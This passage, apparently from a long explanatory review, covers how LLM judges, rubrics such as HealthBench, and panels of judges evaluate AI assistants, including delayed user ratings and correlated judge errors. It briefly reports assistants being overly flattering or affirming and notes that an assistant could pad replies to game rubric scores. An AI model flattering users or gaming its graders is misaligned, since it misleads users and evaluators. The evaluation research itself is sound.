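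The check on the judge was also lenient. More than 95% of the judge's grades fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a program that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The result rules out many gross errors but is little evidence of how well the judge separated mild from moderate cases, and the 8% and 5% in the table depend on that distinction.

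The researchers compared the grades with users' approval in a separate set of conversations, on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of potential to disempower, conversations graded moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the reply people would prefer and supplies scores for training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower.

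A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any, so these results don't show that users approved of being harmed. The researchers give the example of a doctor, who has great influence over a patient and usually uses it well. Someone who asked for a message and liked the result may have had good reason to give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues say that the ratings may point to a tension between what people prefer now and what empowers them later, but could also reflect a lasting wish to defer. Either way, users usually rate a conversation before they have lived with the result, so a judge that predicts their ratings well may be a poor guide to how they fared.

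### Ratings two days later

One way to learn more is to ask the same person again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to do this. When someone talked to a chatbot about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompted them for ratings on five-point scales. If an email on the same topic with similar wording later appeared in their Gmail, the extension displayed the old conversation and prompted them for new ratings. For example, an email confirming a hotel booking might trigger a request to rate the chatbot's travel advice again.

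Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both sets of ratings, an average of 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Fell | Rose | Unchanged | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | 17 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | 31 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 42 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | 48 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
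| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | 56 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Participants mostly became more critical. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not stay significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The p-values look odd next to the counts, since 29 changes in clarity, all downward, would normally give a p-value far below the reported 0.068. The researchers may have averaged each person's ratings before running the test. The test gives 0.068 when four people's averages fall and nobody's rises, so the evidence may come from very few participants.

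The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another found parts of a recipe confusing while following it and needed help from YouTube, though that conversation was not rated. Reconsidering could also raise a score, as when a participant who had asked about a school project rated the reply as more relevant and accurate after reading several papers.

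A judge could have caught some of these faults at once. With access to the current policy, it could have seen that ChatGPT's account was out of date. But the participant who used the recipe also complained that the meal was less than she had expected, which she could find out only by trying it.

A later rating isn't necessarily better. If the man's manager is in a bad mood when she reads his email, he may blame the assistant for a good reply. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight may have affected the new ratings and that they had no objective record of results. The study may also have made people more critical, since one participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily chatbots affirm what users say. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. About 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework, and two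 days is far too short for a career change or the end of a relationship.

Some effects appear only over many conversations. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest assessment of the situation. A judge that grades each reply separately could approve all of them. Reading the whole series could let it detect the repetition, but not determine whether the other person was busy.

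Anderson and colleagues suggest contacting willing users days or weeks later, and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale in larger studies. An easier method is to have a judge score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. However, Anderson and colleagues note that researchers must first establish which behaviours predict the outcomes that matter. Until then, a high score shows only that the assistant's behaviour matches someone's view of how a good adviser should behave.

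### Who decides what is good for the user?

If a busy user asks an assistant to shorten his email and doesn't mention wanting to learn, a judge might still mark down the reply because it taught him nothing. Such scoring could be called paternalistic, because it replaces what the user wanted with the judge's view of what is good for him.

Sharma and colleagues would have some sympathy with this objection, even though their study is about assistants that may please people too much. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when well intended. The same objection applies to a judge that rewards the assistant for doing so.

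Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing that wellbeing be a mode users choose. Users would also pick a role for the assistant: a concierge carries out the request, a collaborator thinks it through with them, and a coach challenges them. An assistant that disagreed would have to explain why briefly, referring to the user's stated goals or to evidence, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode. Anderson and colleagues accept that this would not remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels still steer people.

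The paper also argues that the present approach isn't neutral, because training an assistant to win immediate approval affects people's lives too, usually without anyone measuring how. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign of where this can lead. People trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. This is a strong argument against treating approval as the only measure of good advice, but it doesn't show that a judge knows what would be better for a particular person.

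The proposal answers the objection best when the user has stated a goal and asked for a coach, because a judge that holds the assistant to that goal is applying the user's own standard. If the judge has to infer the goal from the draft, the user has neither chosen the standard nor had a chance to reject it. Philosophers also disagree about wellbeing, which some identify with pleasure and others with living up to one's potential. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one theory, but a judge needs a working definition, and whoever writes the prompt chooses it for the users.

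A user's right to overrule the assistant also changes what counts as a good reply. Suppose the man has chosen an assistant that coaches him, and it warns him that the three-sentence email sounds curt. He says he wants it anyway, and the assistant writes it. Under GoalPref-Bench's instructions, the judge could well record that the assistant gave in to an immediate preference. Under Anderson and colleagues' principles, the assistant did the right thing. The transcript shows whether the assistant warned the user and whether he then decided for himself, so a developer could tell the judge to treat this case differently from one where the assistant stopped mentioning the problem.

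A judge also should not reward disagreement for its own sake. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. They counted how often people asked the chatbot to interpret a situation, pass judgement, make a decision or write something for them. These requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The balanced chatbot's share was lower by only about one message in a hundred, but the difference suggests that challenging people can lead them to hand over their judgement about as much as affirming them does.

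## Rubrics that turn a user's needs into criteria

When a judge rates the email to the manager from 1 to 10, it has to decide what a good email needs, check whether this one has it, and weigh its strengths against its faults. With a rubric, a person or another model has already decided what to look for and how many points each item is worth. The judge only has to answer narrow questions, such as whether the new email is shorter than the draft.

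To combine the answers into one score, let *w*ᵢ be the points for criterion *i*, and let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A common formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Criteria with negative points describe faults, such as inventing an excuse. They can lower the total in the numerator, but they don't count towards the maximum in the denominator. If the total is negative, the score is zero.

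### Two emails and five criteria

Suppose a writing teacher has read the user's request and his draft but not the manager's message, and writes a rubric for the new email. Email A is the assistant's original reply, which declines because of the user's commitments and says he is confident the manager will find the right person. Email B keeps the thanks and the colleague's name:

> Thank you for putting my name forward. I can't lead this project because my current commitments need my full attention this quarter. Priya knows the client well and would be a good choice.

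| Criterion | Points | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is shorter than the draft | 3 | met | met |
| States the refusal in the first sentence | 3 | met | not met |
| Contains no apology | 2 | met | met |
| Gives the reason in one sentence | 2 | met | met |
| Gives a reason that isn't in the draft | −5 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 10/10 | 7/10 |

Email A gets full marks but risks the manager's goodwill, because she had asked for a name and A doesn't give one. The judge made no mistakes, and opening with the refusal is sensible advice for someone who wants to sound confident. But the rubric lacks a criterion such as "suggests someone else to lead the project", and the teacher couldn't have known from the request that the manager wanted a suggestion.

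If the teacher added that criterion and gave it *w* points, A would score 10/(10 + *w*) and B would score (7 + *w*)/(10 + *w*). B would win only if the criterion was worth more than 3 points. So she would have to know that the name matters and that it matters more than the opening sentence. For the second user, whose manager only wants a one-line no, adding the same criterion could make the wrong email win.

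### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 conversations about health. A language model generated most of them from situations that physicians had listed. An assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades it. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, one for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). They include 34 standard "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, for important behaviour such as sending people to emergency care.

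The grader checks one criterion at a time. Its prompt, reproduced in *MEDIC* (2024), tells it to explain its decision and then mark the criterion as met or not met. The reply must satisfy every part of a criterion, but it needn't include every item in a list that begins with "such as".

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia was bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure despite treatment. The assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It missed 10 points because it didn't tell the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, and 8 more because it gave no specific dose. It also had 10 points deducted for not directing the clinician to emergency help at all.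 Its total on these four criteria was −3 out of a possible 25, so its score was zero. Because the physicians counted the missing call for help twice, good advice about fluids couldn't make up for it.

### Criteria for context and communication

HealthBench has criteria for several of the qualities discussed in earlier sections. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, the criteria for context awareness cover whether a reply fits the user's role, region and earlier messages, and whether the assistant asks for clarification when needed. The criteria for communication cover whether a reply is clear, well structured and at the right technical level for its reader, so a physician and a worried parent who ask about the same drug should get different explanations.

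Asking questions doesn't always earn points. In another example, a clinician has a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen is falling fast. The context-awareness criterion is "Response is relevant and does not seek unnecessary context". The assistant met it, but got only half marks overall because it didn't recommend emergency care early and clearly. The rubric's author had already decided that this clinician needed immediate help rather than questions, so the grader didn't have to make that judgment.

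*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires whoever writes the answer key to separate the questions the assistant must ask from those that would merely be useful, before anyone scores a reply. An assistant that misses one essential question, or asks it too late, gets 2 out of 5.

Most of HealthBench's patients are invented, so they cannot say whether the physicians chose the right criteria. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) warns that automated tests of health advice may overestimate how much models help, because they assume users know which facts to share.

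### Agreement with physicians

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements, which cover 29,511 combinations of a reply and a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each combination, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

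GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.709, while the figure among physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by ignoring the rarer label. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so always answering "met" would give a macro F1 of about 0.44.

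Physicians disagreed most about seeking context, at 30.0%. Borgohain and Mariathas also compared conversations by the kind of uncertainty a separate group of physicians had found in them.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The physicians apparently disagreed much more about replies when the user had left something out, but no more when the medicine itself was uncertain. This fits the argument from missing evidence, since a physician can't know from medical expertise what a particular patient forgot to mention. Although the effect is clear, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

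In other tests, graders agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), using a similar F1 measure on 52 HealthBench conversations, reports 0.667 to 0.674 between graders and physicians and 0.728 among physicians. The grading prompt also affects scores. When Han and Kim (2026) tested five recent judges on 1,000 HealthBench items in *Agreement Without Alignment*, macro F1 was 0.619 with the official grading prompt and about 0.68 when the judges used the guidelines written for human annotators.

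### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

HealthBench no longer separates the best assistants well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, meaning that further differences in score increasingly reflect noise rather than better answers. It recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Physicians also wrote the rubrics for this test.

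| Score out of 100, adjusted for length | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. An assistant asked for a short email could exploit the same weakness in a rubric by adding thanks, a name, a reason and an offer to help later.

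A high score also doesn't show that the assistant understood the person asking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at the launch of HealthBench Professional, physicians' answers scored 43.7 and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0. The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web. They may have left out points the rubric called for, or points they thought a colleague wouldn't need, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

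### Does a rubric solve the problem or move it?

A sceptic could say that a rubric only moves the problem of understanding the user from the judge to whoever writes the rubric. To write "suggests someone else to lead the project", the writer has to know that the manager asked for a name. The rubric helps the judge work out *s*(*r*, *p*), whether reply *r* serves purpose *p*, but the writer must first decide what *p* is.

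In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a rubric's author can't anticipate everything. They took answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and had a language model insert one error into each, such as a dangerous dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics often gave both answers the same score, in one case even though the altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high. The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that had changed. Adding criteria for known types of error also helped, but required someone to anticipate the error.

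Another of their experiments shows how much grading depends on whoever writes the rubric. They had three graders of differing ability score pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. The graders' results differed widely with a general rubric, but the weaker graders came much closer to the strongest when they used detailed rubrics that listed the expected facts. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

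The sceptic is right that someone still has to know the need, but it can be worthwhile to move that task from the judge to the rubric's author. Physicians know what most people with chest pain need to hear, and can write it down once for thousands of conversations. A rubric's author also has time to consult other people. Written criteria also give the user something specific to correct, which a score of 9 out of 10 does not. The man with the email could read "states the refusal in the first sentence" and say that he would rather begin with thanks.

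An author can also write a criterion for information she lacks. The teacher could give points to a reply that asks who will read the email, or that offers both a brief version and a warmer one. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* similarly gives credit for a necessary question even if the patient can't answer it. The author has to notice that something is missing, which was possible for the email but is harder when a request looks complete.

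### Experts, users and models as authors

Experts write the best rubrics when the user's need is determined by the experts' subject. A physician can specify the warning that must accompany a drug, but most patients couldn't. Research that Farrow and colleagues cite found that expert-written rubrics tend to be better than model-written ones and closer to people's preferences, but take too much work to produce in large numbers. Other research they cite describes human-written rubrics as reliable but rigid, and model-written ones as broad but imprecise.

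The man with the email knows his own purpose and could write "keeps my colleague's name" in a few seconds, but if he thought of it beforehand, he could have told the assistant. User-written criteria would be more useful for repeated tasks, since someone who sends many emails could write a short list of rules for a judge to apply to every draft. Users may still overlook preferences they notice only when an assistant ignores them, as happened with many of the complaints Balepur and colleagues collected about MyScholarQA. They also can't write a criterion about a medical risk they have never heard of.

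A language model can write a rubric for any request at almost no cost, but its rubrics depend on the material it has to work from. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared automatically produced rubrics with a plain judge on medical cases that came with a physician's advice. Scores based on the rubrics correlated with two physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for the plain judge's scores. The reported p-values imply a sample of only about 50 cases. The model also had a physician's answer to work from, whereas the email comes with none.

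Asking a model to clarify an existing rubric may not help either. Han and Kim had five judges apply rubrics, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Clearer wording can therefore make judges interpret a criterion more consistently without bringing their interpretation closer to people's.

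### Rubrics made by comparing answers

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to make model-written rubrics more precise. They argue that a model asked directly for a rubric tends to produce a long list with many overlapping criteria. Most rubrics in an existing collection had at least seven criteria, and removing a few at random changed the trained judge's accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

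Their method starts with pairs of answers for which the preferred one is known. A large model analyses each answer on the qualities relevant to the request and must quote the words that support each point. It then writes a short rubric explaining why one answer is better. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. They then train a small model on 3,000 examples to write such rubrics.

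The table shows how often judges built on the small model Qwen3-8B picked the preferred answer on three benchmarks.

| Method | RewardBench | RMBench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| CDRRM | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Also training the judge raised the average to 87.0%, and a larger model reached 88.3%. The method helped most on RMBench, which includes pairs designed to mislead judges with length or style. In one pair, a user asked for an executive summary of a company. The judge without a rubric chose a long, heavily formatted answer that broke off mid-sentence. CDRRM produced two rules, requiring the summary to be complete and to have no unrequested headings or bullet points. With those rules, the judge chose the short answer.

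This is good evidence that a well-chosen rubric improves a small judge, but the model that writes the rubric is given both answers first. Comparing emails A and B would show that only B names a colleague, but without the manager's message, the model could treat the name as a helpful suggestion or, as with the headings, as something nobody had asked for. If both emails left the name out, comparing them would not show that it was missing. The benchmarks also test whether a judge picks the answer that people or the benchmark's designers preferred, not whether the answer served the person who made the request.

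### Judges that look for evidence

A judge can also try to find what the rubric's author didn't know. You and colleagues define an "agent-as-a-judge" as one that carries out explicit checks and uses the results to reach its verdict. They describe the process as a loop, which in simplified notation is

$$E_{t+1} = u(E_t,\; o_t)$$

Here *E*ₜ is the evidence the judge has at step *t*, and *o*ₜ is the result of its next check, such as opening a file. The function *u* adds the result to the evidence, and the judge bases its verdict on the evidence it has after the final check. The list of checks may be fixed in advance, or the judge may choose each one based on the result of the previous one.

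This definition covers a judge that reads another's reasons and reconsiders, but not several judges that give separate overall scores. Two judges that haven't seen the manager's message still can't learn what it said from each other.

You and colleagues identify two kinds of evidence that ordinary judges lack. One is the state of files, databases and web pages after an assistant has acted. *InclusionMed* includes a test that uses such evidence, PhysicianBench, in which agents work with electronic health records. A program checks whether the agent changed the record correctly, a rubric covers its reasoning and notes, and the agent must satisfy both to pass. The other kind is outside knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Farrow and colleagues found that looking facts up exposed some errors that the rubrics had missed, but also raised objections to the original answers.

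For the email, some of the missing facts are in places that a judge could search, while others are known only to the user.

| Missing fact | Where a judge could find it |
|---|---|
| Whether the colleague still works at the company | The staff directory |
| What the manager asked for | The user's mailbox, with his permission |
| How he usually writes to her | His earlier emails, as a guide only |
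| Whether he still wants to keep her goodwill | Only by asking him |
| Whether he wants a lesson in writing today | Only by asking him |

Access to the mailbox would make a large difference here, because the manager's message explains why the name matters and would distinguish this user from the one whose manager wants a one-line no. But a mailbox also contains other people's private messages, and a company may reasonably refuse to open it just to grade an assistant.

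Looking for evidence doesn't always improve a judge's verdicts. You et al. compared five judges that look for evidence on three benchmarks, mostly about which answer people prefer, and found uneven gains. They call for tests of how well a judge finds evidence, since a preference between two finished answers may not depend on anything the judge could look up.

The judge could also ask the user whether he wants to keep the manager's goodwill, if he is still available and willing to answer. But a person would then have to help with each verdict, which would remove much of the saving that led the developer to use a judge. The developer could instead ask a sample of users about their emails and turn the common answers into criteria for similar requests. Where users disagree, she could write a criterion that rewards the assistant for asking the user.

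## Panels of judges and shared errors

A developer who doubts a single judge's score for the email can use several judges and combine their scores. If one judge misreads the user's request, the others can outvote it. But language models make many of the same mistakes, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

Some panels consist of different models, while others put the same question to one model several times. Developers usually combine the verdicts by majority vote, but they can average scores instead, as *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did. That study tested ten models on 300 patient records and needed four scores for each result, more than 10,000 assessments in all. This was too many for its clinical experts, so three judges scored everything. Their average generally agreed well with the experts'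 scores but was consistently stricter. The researchers could correct for this because they had 300 expert scores to compare with.

A developer can also give more weight to judges that did well on labelled examples, or accept a reply only if every judge approves. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested the unanimity rule on database code, for settings where a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection.

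Suppose three judges give the three-sentence email 9, 9 and 3, and the pass mark is 5. The email passes by majority vote and on its average score of 7. If the third judge's score counts double because of its better record, the average drops to 6, which still passes. The email fails if all three judges must pass it.

### Why more judges should help

The mathematical case for panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Take an odd number of voters, *k*, who choose between two answers. Each is right with probability *p*, and they vote independently. The probability that the majority is right is

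$$P_k = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{k-i}$$

Suppose voters make errors independently and each is right with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1%. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

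Voters are independent here if, for a given right answer, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If eight of the nine voters copied the ninth, the group would be right 70% of the time, the same as one voter.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of panels of language models as judges. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards particular models' answers. A mixed panel limits this bias because a judge that favours its own family's style has only one vote.

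### The effective number of votes

How much a panel gains depends on how closely its members' errors are correlated. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 when judge *i* is wrong and 0 when it is right. Assume that every judge's errors have the same variance, *σ*², and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation, *φ*. The share of judges who are wrong about an item then has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr]$$

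The first term in the numerator comes from the *k* judges themselves and the second from the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. With *n* independent judges, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

If *φ* is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and if *φ* is 1, they count as one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges:

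$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

A hundred judges with the same correlation would count as 100/39.7, or about 2.5 votes. Adding more judges would never raise the total above 1/*φ*, or 2.56.

The judges in that study were each wrong about 32% of the time. With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 59% of the time, compared with about 32% if their errors were independent.

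The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, though Kohli got almost the same result, 2.16, from a method without this assumption. The formula also measures how much extra votes steady the panel's average, so it doesn't by itself give the panel's accuracy.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel had two models from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main tests used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label was the reference verdict.

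To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them. For each item, a program drew every judge's vote at random, based on that judge's actual pattern of errors at that level, and took the majority. It repeated this 10,000 times. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where a judge has to pick the better answer.

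| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 points |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 points |

On the three inference datasets, the panel scored 8 to 22 points below the prediction. It beat its own best member only on MNLI, and by a negligible margin. Verga and colleagues compared their panel with one large judge rather than with its best member, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. A developer needs labelled examples to identify the best member. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so a developer without labels would have done better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

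Agreement among the judges was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, judges this accurate would almost never have all chosen the same wrong answer, but they did so on 29 items. On 22 more, every judge was wrong but they chose different wrong answers.

Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the most correlated was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.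 Removing Gemini from the panel raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's pattern of errors from how the judges agree and disagree, raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI but lowered it on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered the panel's accuracy by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

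### How much of this is ambiguity?

Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because people often disagreed about these sentences too. When every judge missed the most common human answer on MNLI, an average of 35% of people had given the answer the panel chose. If all nine judges share a reasonable minority reading, they are still counted as making the same mistake.

Kohli's comparison with people shows that expecting nine effective votes was unrealistic. Ten simulated human labels per item, drawn independently from the hundred real ones, counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because people disagreed far more on some items than on others, which by itself makes errors coincide. The judges' score of about two therefore fits a panel roughly half as independent as a human one, rather than a quarter.

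But ambiguity doesn't explain the rest. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where each pair has a fixed right answer, they had 1.99.

None of the four tests covered whether an assistant had understood a user. Judging whether one sentence follows from another doesn't require knowing anyone's purpose, and RewardBench doesn't check answers against the needs of the person who asked. The correlation on questions of intent could be lower or higher than 0.391, and a developer would have to measure it on conversations that the users themselves had judged.

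### Thirty-two judges, and one judge asked five times

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the same three datasets. By the formula above, the 32 judges counted as 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges did.

The researchers argue that this measure throws information away. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, a judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are equally wrong, though the second label is much closer to what people think. They therefore compared the full spread of the judges' votes with the full spread of the human labels. Let *E* be the average squared distance between the two, and let *J* be the distance to expect from the label of one randomly chosen person. With *m* people, the expected distance falls to *J*/*m*, so the panel is worth

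$$\nu = \frac{J}{E}$$

people. On MNLI, *J* was about 0.454 and *E* was 0.197, which makes the 32 judges worth 2.3 people. On SNLI and AlphaNLI they were worth 3.75 and 3.45. A different panel of 32, which labelled online comments as toxic or not, was worth 1.5.

These figures are discouraging for a developer who wants to know how users differ. If seven in ten people prefer one version of the email, a panel that votes nine to zero misrepresents them, even if it picks the version most of them prefer. The researchers estimate that more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the 32 judges had already reached 94% to 96% of the limit on the three inference datasets.

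Choosing the panel's members well helped more. The researchers tested every possible panel of five and seven judges and found that a panel of only the most accurate models was never the best. Replacing one or two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more varied. The strong models they removed had largely duplicated one another's votes. The search used items whose labels were already known, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

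Asking one judge several times adds even less variety. When Yang and colleagues tried this on pairs designed to mislead judges, they found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. The smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because its accuracy was below 50% with one vote, five independent votes should have lowered it to about 43%, but the votes were too alike to change it much. Panels that mixed model families did worse than independent judges would have.

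### Why different companies' models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

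Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models built on the same architecture. But accurate models also made more similar errors than less accurate ones, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. A panel made up of the best model from each leading company may therefore have less varied errors than its developer expects.

The same study had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, in the email example, if the assistant treated the thanks and the colleague's name as padding, a judge trained on much the same text may do the same, and so may the other eight members of the panel.

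Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found shared errors among current rubric-based judges of different designs. They compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type as Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

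On all seven sets of replies and essays with graded ratings, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On one set of assistants' replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between judges and people. Most judges also gave lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubric. If so, the judges shared errors partly because the rubric left out those conventions, and a tenth judge using the same rubric would have lacked them too.

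### Correcting for a shared bias

Some shared errors follow a pattern that a statistical model can detect. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, separate the quality of a reply from other features that sway several judges at once, such as its length. In simplified form, the score that judge *j* gives to reply *i* is

$$x_{ij} = a_j\,q_i + b_j\,c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

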